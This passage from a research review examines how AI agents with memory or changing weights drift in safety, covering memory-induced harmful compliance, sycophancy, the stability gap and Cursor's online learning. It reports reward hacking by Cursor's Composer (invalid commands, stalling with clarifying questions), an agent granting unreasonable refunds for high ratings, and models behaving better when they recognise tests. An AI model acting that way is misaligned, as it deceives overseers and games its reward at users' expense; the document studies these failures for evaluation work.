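| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 | 22.0 | 17.0 | 30.1 | 36.8 | 26.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 | 64.0 | 49.0 | 24.5 | 32.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 | 51.0 | 41.0 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 | 79.0 | 68.0 | 15.6 | 24.5 | 16.0 |

GPT-4o's rate on BrowserART rose by 14 points with notes but by only one point with the control text. By the formula above, the other 13 points come from what the notes contain.

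The household results are harder to interpret because the control text lowered some models' rates. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 30.1% with no memory to 26.8% with the control text, and Qwen3-235B's rate fell too. GPT-4o had written this text by expanding the system instructions with further details, clarifications and constraints. The text may have made some models more cautious, in which case the formula exaggerates the effect of the notes. Notes of the same length and layout about unrelated work would be a stricter control.

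Zhao and colleagues also ran a web agent built on Qwen3-32B for more than 800 steps. Its rate on Agent-SafetyBench rose from about 52% to just over 55%, or about 20 more of the 657 cases. The rise was modest for that much experience, but the rate never returned to its starting level.

### Why harmless notes make an agent less careful

Zhao and colleagues explain this by saying that the notes record how to act but not when to refrain. In one example, the agent was told to light a candle and put it in a cabinet. One of its notes recommended activating key components such as lighting, which is sensible advice for finding things in a dark room. The agent cited this note as a reason to light the candle, then planned to put the candle in the cabinet.

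Three paid annotators examined cases in which notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, and assigned each a main cause. For GPT-4o on BrowserART, 45% of the cases involved notes about actions that are dangerous only in some settings, as with the candle. Another 50% involved general routines, such as opening something and then placing an object inside. In the other 5%, the notes mainly helped the agent format its answer correctly, so it completed a harmful task it had previously failed.

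Formatting matters more in the household tests, where it accounts for 39% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's cases. In those cases the agent may have become more competent rather than less cautious, and its score without memory made it look safer than it was. The danger to the household is the same either way, but testers can tell whether competence or caution changed if they record whether each harmless outcome was a refusal or a failure.

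The number of notes the software retrieves per request also affects the results. GPT-4o carried out more harmful web tasks when this number was higher, although each note was harmless. In the household tests, an agent built on Qwen3-14B did consistently worse with seven or nine notes than with one or three. A developer who raises this number after the safety test has changed the system, even if the memory is the same.

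*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, describes a general pattern in which saved information is legitimate in its original context but becomes unsafe when a system reuses it more widely. Such entries are hard to catch by reading the memory, because a note about switching on the lights, for example, looks harmless.

To test the effect of saved refusals, Zhao and colleagues mixed experience from 50 harmful tasks into the agent's memory. When the notes showed the agent carrying out the tasks, its compliance with harmful requests kept rising. When they showed refusals, alone or mixed with successes, compliance rose much less, but the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks. The repeated test therefore needs harmless tasks as well, because a test with only harmful requests would miss this drop and give a perfect score to an agent that refused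 everything.

### A coding agent, a refund policy and saved tools

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger change in a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through 50 ordinary software problems in three rounds and saved strategies distilled from its attempts. Shao and colleagues then gave it 160 requests for malicious programs. It refused 99.4% of them without memory and 54.4% with the saved strategies, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The remaining 25% of answers given with the saved strategies were neither refusals nor successes, and the grading scale has intermediate scores for irrelevant or unfinished code.

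This comparison has no equal-length control, and the instructions changed along with the memory. The original prompt had a single sentence telling the model that it was a helpful coding assistant. The later prompt also encouraged it to learn from earlier successes and use them to complete the current task, which might lower the refusal rate by itself. The wording around the memory does affect refusals, since the rate rose to 66.9% when Shao and colleagues told the agent to treat its memories as reference only and to decide independently. Someone using that agent would experience the 45-point fall, but the comparison doesn't show how much of it the strategies caused.

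They also followed a customer-service agent through 100 simulated conversations, testing it on the same 10 queries after every 10 conversations. Its behaviour was stable until the test at round 60, when it became much worse. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund a few rounds earlier and received a high rating, then began to associate refunds with high ratings. This was one run with only 10 queries, so the timing may be due to chance. But the late change differs sharply from the early rise and plateau that Zhao and colleagues found, and an evaluator who stopped after 50 rounds would have missed it.

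A larger experiment used 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. The researchers wrote the memories themselves, giving each agent three past successes and three past failures. In more than 60% of cases, leading models chose the action with the best record over the one that served the user. In one case, a medical agent reassured someone who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. None of the seven models behaved this way with an empty memory. A skewed record can therefore mislead a capable model, but because the memories were written by hand, the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary use produces such a record.

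Agents can save tools as well as notes. Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of similar tasks. In the first task of a pair, the agent might write and save a small program to unpack an archive file. The second might involve an archive with a malicious file path that could overwrite part of the operating system. On average, the agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases. In just over half of these failures, the saved program was flawed. In the rest, the agent used a sound program without the necessary checks.

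The 65.5% figure does not come from a before-and-after comparison, and language models also write insecure code from scratch. To measure the effect of saving programs, a tester should compare these agents with ones that have to write a new program for the second task.

The agents were even worse at judging other people's tools. Shao and colleagues made 371 samples by hiding malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, then asked agents to turn the samples into tools. The highest refusal rate among the six models was only 7.3%. Explicitly telling that model to check for safety raised its rate to 69%.

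### Chatbots that remember what a user believes

For consumer chatbots, which people mostly use to ask questions, the main concern about memory is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. A chatbot that has saved a user's mistaken belief may repeat it months later in answer to a neutral question, after the user has forgotten mentioning it.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, built a test from 598 questions with known answers. Of these, 398 concern science or medicine, and 200 are moral dilemmas on which people broadly agree. For each question, language models simulated an earlier conversation in which a user expressed a belief that leads to a particular wrong answer. The model under test then received the question with no history, with the whole conversation, or with the snippets that a commercial memory system had extracted from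 it. The sycophancy rate is

*P*(answer = the user's wrong option | answer with no history = correct),

the share of initially correct answers that switch to the user's mistake.

On the moral dilemmas, GPT-5.2's rate was 5.7% when it read the whole conversation, 18.1% with the memory system Zep, 34.3% with MemOS and 41.2% with Mem0. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 1.6% with the conversation to 40.2% with Mem0. The effect was much smaller on science and medicine, where GPT-5.2's rate was 1.1% with the conversation and at most 3.7% with any of the memory systems.

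Extra length can't explain the moral results, because Mem0 added about 47 tokens per dilemma yet did more damage than the full conversation. Bensal and colleagues blame the extraction step, which tends to keep what the user claimed and discard what the assistant replied. When the assistant in the simulated conversation criticised the user's view instead of supporting it, Mem0's sycophancy rate fell only from 43.7% to 42.1%. Zep's fell from 24.8% to 15.7%, presumably because its memories retained some of the criticism. When the user admitted the mistake, Mem0's rate dropped to 6.9%.

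Memory can also improve answers. When the user's stored belief was right, memory corrected 72% to 87% of the moral answers the model had initially got wrong. The memory systems therefore seem to pull the model towards whatever they have stored.

It is debatable whether all of this counts as a fault. An assistant that knows a user's values might reasonably apply them to a moral question, though perhaps not to a dilemma on which nearly everyone agrees. *PersistBench* (2026) limits memory-induced sycophancy to questions whose proper answer doesn't depend on who is asking. *OP-Bench* (2026) uses a wider definition that includes agreeing with a user about a memory the system doesn't have. Two benchmarks can therefore give the same chatbot quite different sycophancy scores.

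The choice of baseline matters as much as the definition. Like Bensal and colleagues, *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) compares memory systems with two baselines, in which the model has either an empty memory or the full conversation history. Without the full-history baseline, a tester could blame a memory system for an error that the model would also make after reading the whole conversation. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) proposes testing filters that limit what an agent saves, and tracking how much useful personalization remains. The trade-off is the same as with saved refusals, because the safest filter would save nothing and so remove the useful personalization too.

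### Benchmarks that start with a misleading memory

Filling a memory through ordinary work takes time, and some benchmarks supply one ready-made. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models memories that mixed correct entries with subtly misleading ones, such as a personal story about coffee curing a headache. Its 108 advice questions cover areas including health, finance and privacy, and another 83 cases involve tool workflows. Each case has three rounds of related but different questions, and each answer goes into the memory before the next round. In some runs, a simulated user also praises risky shortcuts and complains about cautious answers.

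The misleading memories made unsafe advice much more common. In the first round, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe advice in 67% of cases with the memory and 27.3% without it. Biased feedback increased unsafe advice further. By the third round, GPT-5 gave it in 78% of cases with feedback and 59% without.

In the workflow tests, Qwen3-32B's harmful-compliance rate rose over three rounds both with and without memory. It went from 77.1% to 86.9% to 89.2% with memory, and from 78.3% to 83.1% to 89.2% without it. The agent without memory carried nothing from one round to the next, so the later questions must have been harder. Rising scores across different questions are therefore not enough to show drift. A tester can detect drift by repeating the identical test or by running a no-memory control on every new set of questions.

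The memories in this benchmark are misleading by design, so its rates describe what happens once a memory is misleading. Attackers can also plant such memories, and Chen and colleagues include this kind of memory poisoning in their survey.

### Judges, invented histories and older models

Most of these experiments rely on a language model to decide whether a response was harmful. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o and say that its verdicts correlate strongly with people's. Some judging errors do little harm in a before-and-after test. Suppose the judge wrongly marks a share *a* of safe responses as harmful and misses a share *b* of the harmful ones. If the true rate is *R*, the measured rate is

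*a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*R*.

Subtracting one rate from the other cancels the constant *a*, so the measured change is 1 − *a* − *b* times the true change. If both error rates are 5%, a real rise of 13 points is measured as 11.7. The judge therefore slightly understates the effect, provided its error rates stay the same.

A judge's errors may change as an agent's memory fills up. Notes can make the agent write tidier, more confident plans, and a judge might score those as more compliant than a muddled plan with the same content. People should therefore check large samples of responses from both before and after the memory fills up. Xie and colleagues report that their judge agreed with human labels on 96.2% of 50 responses, which can't be right, because each response is worth two percentage points. Their criteria also count an answer as unsafe if it doesn't warn about the risk, which may be why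 models scored badly even with no memory. Bensal and colleagues largely avoid such judging errors because their questions have fixed answer options.

The conversation histories are another weakness. Bensal and colleagues asked people to rate 50 of their science conversations, and a majority of raters found 90% of them at least partly realistic, close to the 94% for real chats. But at least one rater called the conversation very realistic in only 38% of cases, compared with 96% for real chats. Each science conversation was also a single short exchange, with at most four turns per speaker. A year of chatbot use leaves a record full of changed opinions, jokes and unfinished projects, and it isn't obvious whether that would weaken the effect of a mistaken belief or make the correction harder to find. The study tested memory services that developers build into their own products, so the results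 may not hold for the memory features of the big consumer chatbots.

Finally, many of the models are old. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the newest model that Zhao and colleagues tested, DeepSeek-V3.2, is from late 2025. Their rates shouldn't be applied to models released a year later. However, a stronger model is not necessarily safer once it has a memory. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest harmful-compliance rate of the seven models on BrowserART but the highest on the household tests, both before and after it received its notes. The sycophancy results come from more recent models, and memory affected all of them.

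## Testing a system whose weights keep changing

A tester can measure how an assistant's stored notes affect it by clearing the memory and asking the same questions again. Nobody can remove recent learning from a network's weights in the same way, so the tester has to compare saved versions of the whole model. The result depends on which versions the tester saves, which questions they ask, and how they combine a long series of scores into one number.

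### Four ways to summarize a series of scores

Researchers who study continual learning usually train a network on a sequence of tasks and check whether it can still do the earlier ones. Let *A*(*i*, *n*) be the accuracy on task *i* after update number *n*, and let *T*ᵢ be the update at which training on task *i* ends. After *k* tasks, the average accuracy is

ACC = (1/*k*) Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ *A*(*i*, *T*ₖ),

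and the average forgetting is

FORG = (1/(*k* − 1)) Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ⁻¹ [*A*(*i*, *T*ᵢ) − *A*(*i*, *T*ₖ)].

Both formulas use only scores from the ends of tasks. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning*, added measures that use the scores in between. Minimum accuracy takes the lowest score that each earlier task reached at any time after the network had learned it, and averages those:

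min-ACC = (1/(*k* − 1)) Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ⁻¹ min *A*(*i*, *n*), over all *n* with *T*ᵢ < *n* ≤ *T*ₖ.

Worst-case accuracy combines this with the score on the newest task:

WC-ACC = (1/*k*) *A*(*k*, *T*ₖ) + (1 − 1/*k*) min-ACC.

Suppose an assistant first learns to decline harmful requests, with accuracy measured as the refusal rate, and then learns to write code in a new language. After the first task, it declines 96% of harmful requests. This falls to 40% early in the second task but recovers to 94% by the end, when accuracy on the new language is 90%. The assistant looks fine on average accuracy, which is 92%, and on forgetting, which is two points. But its minimum accuracy is 40% and its worst-case accuracy is 65%. If each update was released immediately, some users had an assistant that carried out most harmful requests.

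Ordinary use isn't divided into labelled tasks, so De Lange and colleagues also define windowed forgetting, the largest fall between any two tests within a set number of consecutive tests. *Overcoming the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2023) argues that their worst-case measures can't be used to compare models, because these measure each model's fall from its own best score. That is a fair criticism of windowed forgetting, but models can be compared on minimum accuracy, which is an absolute score.

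### What tests between tasks revealed

De Lange and colleagues trained small image classifiers with experience replay, which stores some old examples and mixes them into the training on new ones. In their Split-MiniImagenet benchmark, the network learns 100 image classes in 20 tasks of five classes each, with about 200 updates per task. Tests at the task boundaries gave an average accuracy of 32.9%. Tests after every update gave a worst-case accuracy of 4.1% and a minimum accuracy on earlier tasks of 0.5%, which is below the 1% expected from random guessing among 100 classes.

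The figures differ in what they measure as well as in when the tests took place. Of the 4.1%, 3.6 points come from the newest task, on which the formula implies the network scored about 73%. When De Lange and colleagues kept to one measure and tested only every 1,000 updates, the minimum accuracy was 3.6% instead of 0.5%, so timing explains only a small part of the difference on this benchmark.

The effect of test frequency is much clearer on Split-MNIST, a simpler benchmark of handwritten digits. The measured minimum accuracy was 91.3% with tests every 100 updates and 73.0% with tests after every update. On a third benchmark, Split-CIFAR10, testing every 100 updates missed a fall to zero accuracy on one task in two of the five runs.

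De Lange and colleagues named this drop and recovery the stability gap. It had gone unnoticed because researchers normally tested only at the end of each task, when much of the lost accuracy had returned.

Frequent testing has a drawback, because the lowest of many scores partly reflects bad luck. Suppose an assistant's true refusal rate stays at 95% and a tester measures it 200 times, with 100 fresh requests each time. The lowest score will typically be about 88% by chance alone. With 1,000 requests per test, it would be about 93%. The same effect appears in the Split-MNIST results, where the largest fall within 100 tests was 27.8 points with 100 test images per task, 21.2 with 1,000, and 20.8 with the full test set.

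### Why performance falls and then recovers

When a new task begins, the network already does well on the old examples, so the gradient of their loss is close to zero. The first training steps therefore follow the new data almost entirely. Once those steps have raised the loss on the old examples, replaying them produces a larger gradient and the network relearns what it lost.

*Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven, 2023) reports the same drop even when the network trained on all its old data along with the new, so better replay is unlikely to prevent it.

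A model with two weights, *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, is enough to see why. The old example is the input (1, 0) with target 0, and the new example is the input (1, 1) with target 1. The weights start at (0, 0), so the model gets the old example exactly right. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors on both examples, and the step size is 0.5.

The first step moves the weights to (0.5, 0.5), which makes the new answer right but puts the old one off by 0.5. The old answer's error falls to 0.25 after the second step and below 0.01 after the twentieth, as the weights approach (0, 1), where both answers are right. The old example was part of the training the whole time. A tester who looked only before the first step and after the twentieth would have seen almost no change in the old answer.

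Raising *w*₂ alone would have led to the same weights without disturbing the old answer. Hess and colleagues argue that such harmless routes probably exist in large networks too, but that standard training doesn't take them. Their attempt to steer training along a better route gave no clear and consistent benefit. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) did substantially reduce the drop, by making the switch to the new task less abrupt.

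The drop also depends on how much the new data differ from the old. De Lange and colleagues taught a network the same digits at three different angles. When they increased the rotation between tasks from 10 to 80 degrees, average accuracy fell by 6.6 points, but minimum accuracy fell from 94.3% to 69.2%. But *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024) reports that other researchers have since found the gap even when all the tasks come from the same distribution.

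### Does it happen in language models?

Continued training can temporarily make a model worse, at least at some abilities. In *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024) continued the general training of OpenLlama-3B, a model with 3 billion weights, on 50 billion tokens of medical text. Its average score on four sets of medical questions dropped over the first 5 billion tokens, then rose above its original level. Meanwhile, the model's predictions of medical text improved steadily, so anyone who watched only that measure would have missed the drop.

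Guo and colleagues think the model temporarily lost some of its ability to follow instructions while gaining medical knowledge. As evidence, they show that its scores on common-sense tasks also dipped and recovered. But they tested only once every 5 billion tokens, so they could have missed a deeper, shorter drop before the first test.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Collapse, Repair, and Drift*, looked more closely at the start of training. They adapted three speech-recognition models, each built around a language model, to five Chinese dialects in 391 updates. They tested three learning rates, which scale the size of each update. At the middle rate, all three models' error rates jumped within the first few updates, in both Mandarin and the dialects. Two models then recovered and learned the dialects well, but their Mandarin stayed worse than before. At the highest rate, none of the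 models returned to its starting performance. The training loss only faintly reflected how badly recognition had broken down.

They also prevented the early collapse in two of the models by using updates from another training run for the first 70 steps. Mandarin performance still got worse later. Avoiding the sudden drop therefore doesn't prevent the slow one, so a tester has to look for both.

*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) finds that replaying a model's original training data greatly reduces lasting forgetting, though a model with limited capacity will always forget something. None of these experiments measured whether a model's refusals dropped and then recovered, so it is still unknown whether safety behaviour has its own stability gap.

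### How often to test

How much a short dip in performance matters depends on whether anyone is using the system at the time. If a developer trains a copy for two hours and releases only the result, nobody uses the versions in between, so testing each released version once is enough. But a robot that updates its weights while it works exposes the people around it to every version.

In the robot's case, testing after each update is the only sure way to catch a dip, but it may be too expensive. If a dip lasts 20 updates and the tests come every 100, a schedule that ignores the timing of the dip has a 20% chance of catching it. With five such dips, the chance of missing all of them is still about one in three. The rotated digits suggest that the tester could use the same number of tests better by running more just after the data change, for example when the robot moves to a new building, and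 fewer when the data are changing little.

To catch a slow decline, the tester should compare each version with the one that passed the release test as well as with its predecessor. If the refusal rate falls by half a percentage point with each version, no version looks much worse than the one before. But with a new version every five hours, the loss would reach about 17 points in a week.

### What to ask the updated model

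*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports that most of the loss after further training appears in tests where the model has to write an answer, including coding, mathematics and two safety tests. Scores stay fairly stable on tests where it only chooses an answer, such as MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A developer who reruns only MMLU after each update could easily miss a fall in refusals.

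Even a good test of generated answers can't show whether a model has lost an ability or merely stopped using it. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial grammar, then continued training them on text that used only half the grammar's rules. The share of omitted rules in the models' output quickly fell from about half to almost nothing. But the models could still understand those rules in their input for orders of magnitude more training steps.

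The two kinds of forgetting also respond differently to the learning rate η. The time until the model stops using a rule is proportional to 1/η, while the time until it stops understanding the rule is proportional to 1/η². Reducing the learning rate to a tenth therefore makes the first change take ten times as long and the second a hundred times as long. Luo and colleagues saw a similar separation in a bilingual model trained further on one language.

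If further training teaches a model to stop giving dangerous instructions, the knowledge behind them may remain and could resurface. This fits the Hair-Trigger result that testers can't predict what an update will do from the model's answers before it. But lost refusals may also be easy to recover. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), training on ten examples that changed the assistant's identity lowered the safety score of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 100% to 0%, and training on ten refusals brought it back to about 99%.

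### Models that train themselves

In addition to their memory experiments, Shao and colleagues tested models whose weights changed. They used Absolute-Zero, a method in which one model alternates between inventing programming problems and solving them. They ran it for 200 steps on two models with 7 billion weights each. Every 10 steps, they measured the share of safe responses on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests.

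Safety declined over the run in both models, although the invented problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. Shao and colleagues conclude that the damage accumulates gradually, unlike the sudden change they saw in the customer-service agent with a memory. However, they smoothed the published curves and tested the models every 10 steps, so a brief collapse and recovery would probably not have been visible.

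It isn't clear how far this applies to released chatbots. At least one of the two models started as a base model, which hasn't had the training that normally makes a chatbot behave acceptably, so it had less caution to lose. But a planning agent that started from a finished 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 also became less safe after training on tasks in environments it had generated itself.

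SEAgent, a computer-use agent, chooses its own practice tasks, concentrating on what it recently failed at. Before this training, it refused harmful instructions and avoided clicking on phishing sites, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Afterwards, it carried out the harmful instructions and was no longer cautious about phishing sites. An ordinary refusal test could detect the first change but not the second, because a request such as "read my email" is harmless and the danger appears only on the screen.

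Restoring safety was much harder here than in the experiment with ten refusals. Extra safety training after Absolute-Zero raised one model's share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before Absolute-Zero. Llama-2-7B-Chat may have recovered more easily because it had already received extensive safety training, but nobody has tested this by giving both models the same treatment. Developers shouldn't assume that a short repair will restore lost refusals.

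### Learning from customers at Cursor

Cursor Tab is the clearest commercial example of weights that change with use. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified reward. The model gets 0.75 when a user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it, and 0 when it shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

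0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

so training pushes the model to make a suggestion only when *p* is above 25%.

The training step is valid only for suggestions made by the version it updates, so Cursor has to release each version to collect the data for the next one. A test that takes longer than two hours would delay the next update. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These figures are good evidence that programmers liked the suggestions, but they don't measure whether the accepted code was secure.

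*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar process for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. The company can release a new version every five hours, and tests each one for significant regressions first. In a comparison on real users, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

Composer also learned two ways to earn reward without doing better work. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor found the second through monitoring and changed the reward before the share of responses with edits collapsed.

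Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than in a simulated benchmark, because people complain when the agent doesn't do its job. This is plausible for broken commands and endless questions, but less convincing for harms that users don't notice or are happy with, such as a security hole in working code.

### How a test can change the system

Any test whose results reach the training data also trains the system. Suppose a safety team sends Tab prompts that invite insecure code and never accepts the suggestions. Under the simplified reward, each suggestion earns −0.25, so training makes the model offer fewer suggestions on prompts like those in the test. The next test then looks better, even if the model still suggests the same code to a programmer whose files look different. A tester who accepts a bad suggestion to see what comes next would instead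 reward the model for making it.

How much a test changes the model depends on how many people share it. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so 1,000 test prompts would hardly affect it. For a personal assistant that gets 50 requests a day from its owner, the same test would equal 20 days of ordinary use.

Pausing learning during the test isn't always enough to stop a system from learning from it. Composer learns from logs of past interactions, and a system like that could train on the test once learning resumes, so the developer must also keep the test out of the logs. Testing a disposable copy on a separate machine is usually simpler, and the original can keep learning in the meantime.

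De Lange and colleagues also describe this arrangement, with one processor for training and another for testing. But the result is always a little out of date. If the test takes 50 minutes and the system updates every minute, the score is for a version that is 50 updates old by the time the test finishes.

Another drawback of keeping questions for testing is that the system can't learn from them. De Lange and colleagues therefore tried measuring forgetting on training images. On Split-MiniImagenet, the minimum accuracy was 0.5% for both training and unseen images, but the largest fall within 100 tests was 79.9 points on training images and 64.6 on unseen ones. Training images thus overstated the largest fall, which might be acceptable for an early warning. Using training data to test refusals would be a bad idea, because the results could easily be too optimistic. A model trained on the test's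 harmful requests might refuse those but carry out others.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, was a discrete release, though it is often mentioned alongside systems that learn from their users. OpenAI trained a new version, tested it, and then replaced the old one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists five major updates of this kind in the model's first year. The case is still relevant because users' ratings helped shape the new version, and because that version failed despite a full round of tests.

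The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was flattering users, encouraging their anger and urging them to act on impulse. It changed the system instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

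The update combined several changes, including more recent data, better use of memory and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Before the release, results from the standard tests generally looked good, as did those from a trial with a small number of users. Running these tests more often would not have helped, because OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and the trial judged the model partly by the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had been used in training. If people reward flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and the trial.

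Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because users in the trial liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since said it will add sycophancy tests to the process and may block a release based on testers' impressions, even when the measurements look good.

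## Testing before release where learning could lead

OpenAI tested the same version of the flattering GPT-4o update that users later received. If an assistant keeps learning after release, each user's copy becomes a different version, which doesn't exist yet at the time of testing. But a developer can create some of these versions early by letting copies of the assistant learn from simulated users, and then test them. Pacchiardi and colleagues want to base the evaluation of learning systems on this idea.

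### How the simulated histories work

Suppose a developer plans to release a personal assistant to a million people, and each copy will keep its own memory. The proposal has five steps:

1. Make many copies of the release version.
2. Give each copy a different simulated history, such as six months of requests and reactions from one invented user, and let it learn as it would in use.
3. At regular intervals, pause its learning and run the same tests.
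4. Switch learning back on and continue the history.
5. Use the results from all the copies to train a separate predictor, which takes a copy's current state and its coming inputs and forecasts its later test results.

The tests cover what a copy can do (its capabilities, such as finding security holes) and what it tends to do (its propensities, such as flattering people). Pacchiardi and colleagues borrow this approach from psychology, which describes people by fairly stable traits because a full account of their genes and experiences would be unmanageable. But a copy that has memorized a customer's password or gained permission to make payments could do more harm even if its traits stayed the same, so testers should record such facts and permissions separately.

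The tests also need to be broad, because learning can change behaviour that seems unrelated to what the system learned. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a model that talked about goblins more often after its developer rewarded a nerdy personality, a change that few developers would have a test for.

The inputs can come from a script, from simulated users or from the system's own choices. A script is easy to repeat and suits planned attacks, but it doesn't react to what the copy does, even if the copy deletes the user's files. A simulated user would react, though perhaps not as a real person would. Letting the system choose its own tasks is realistic for some agents, but *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) warns that a robot may avoid situations in which it is likely to fail, and that a fixed benchmark could then give it a misleadingly high score.

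Some tools for this already exist. *SCLATE* (2026) describes software that runs existing agents and memory systems through many sessions and records every call to the model. EvoPathBench, the benchmark in *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), has 1,800 ordered streams of tasks, many built from public trading data. It checks whether an agent applies a lesson to new cases, retains it, and drops it when the rules change. But these tools test ability, and Chen and colleagues point out that evidence about capability doesn't establish safety.

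### Mapping the possibilities and forecasting one copy

Pacchiardi and colleagues want to use the histories for mapping and forecasting. Mapping means finding out which behaviours copies can develop, how often ordinary use leads to them, and how easily an attacker could induce them. Forecasting means predicting which behaviours a particular copy will develop.

A developer might find that 3 of 200 copies became careless with private data, all of them after working for people who shared an account. This suggests a problem with shared accounts, but it isn't enough to tell whether a particular family's copy will become careless. A predictor might use that copy's notes and the family's likely requests to estimate a 20% chance that it will become careless within a month. If the predictor is well calibrated, about one in five copies with that forecast will become careless in that time.

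Mapping is more useful against harm from ordinary use, because it estimates how common that harm will be. Against an attacker, Pacchiardi and colleagues prioritize forecasting, which might reveal that a series of innocent-looking requests is moving a copy toward a dangerous state. The map still helps by showing how far an ordinary copy is from that state.

Training the predictor is an ordinary machine-learning problem. Each training example pairs a copy's state and its next inputs with a later test result, so the predictor can be trained without understanding the mechanism that connects them. Distant forecasts are harder because the copy's own actions affect what it sees next. Pacchiardi and colleagues give the example of a statistical model of how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence builds up in its context. That example concerns learning within a session, and forecasting the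 effects of months of stored memories is much more ambitious.

The predictor may also have few failures to learn from. A developer who tests 200 copies 20 times each gets 4,000 sets of results, but if only three copies go wrong, the predictor has only three examples of how that happens.

### What 200 clean histories establish

With *N* histories, *C* checkpoints and *I* test items, the developer needs *N* × *C* × *I* answers. For 200 histories, 20 checkpoints and 500 items, the developer needs 2 million answers and must also simulate the histories.

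Suppose none of the 200 copies goes wrong. Let *r* be the chance that a randomly chosen history produces a bad copy. If the histories are independent, the chance that all 200 turn out well is (1 − *r*)²⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *r* that makes this chance 5%:

*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 1.49%.

This is close to 3/200, or 1.5%. If something doesn't happen in *n* independent trials, and *n* is above about 30, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3/*n*. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons, crediting the statistician Hanley. Several published series of keyhole operations had reported no major blood vessel injuries that led to death or the loss of a limb. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the rate of such injuries ranged from 4 in 1,000 for the largest series to 12 in 100 for the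 smallest.

Among a million similar users, a rate of 1.5% would mean 15,000 bad copies. Lowering the bound takes many more histories, as the table shows for the same tests.

| Histories, none of them bad | Upper bound | Bad copies among a million, at the bound | Test answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 15,000 | 2 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 30 million |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 300 million |

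The bound depends on the number of histories, so extra checkpoints and test items don't lower it. A developer with a budget of 2 million answers could instead run 2,000 histories with 10 checkpoints each and 100 items per checkpoint, which would lower the bound to 0.15%. But each measurement would be less precise, with the standard error for a copy that refuses 95% of harmful requests rising from about 1 percentage point to 2.2. The developer would also have to simulate ten times as much use.

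The true rate could be zero, so the bound isn't an estimate of it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using upper bounds to be conservative can backfire in later calculations. If one assistant has 200 histories and another has 2,000, all clean, treating their bounds as rates makes the first look ten times as dangerous.

### What the rule of three assumes

The calculation treats the histories as independent. If the developer makes 200 histories by slightly varying 10 scripts, and all variants of a script end the same way, the test provides only 10 independent observations. The bound is then 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%.

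The simulated users must also resemble the real ones, and the tests must catch every bad copy. If the tests catch only half, the bound doubles to about 3%. The tests could miss a copy that misbehaves between checkpoints, or one that recognises the tests and behaves better during them. More tests of the same copy may not expose the second kind. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that if a model adopts a single strategy whenever it infers that it is being tested, this limits what all the sources of evidence can reveal together.

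Even if all of this holds, six-month histories provide no evidence about behavior in the seventh month. If the copies share a memory or weights after release, they could all go wrong together, so a low average rate of bad copies might mean a small chance that a million go bad at once.

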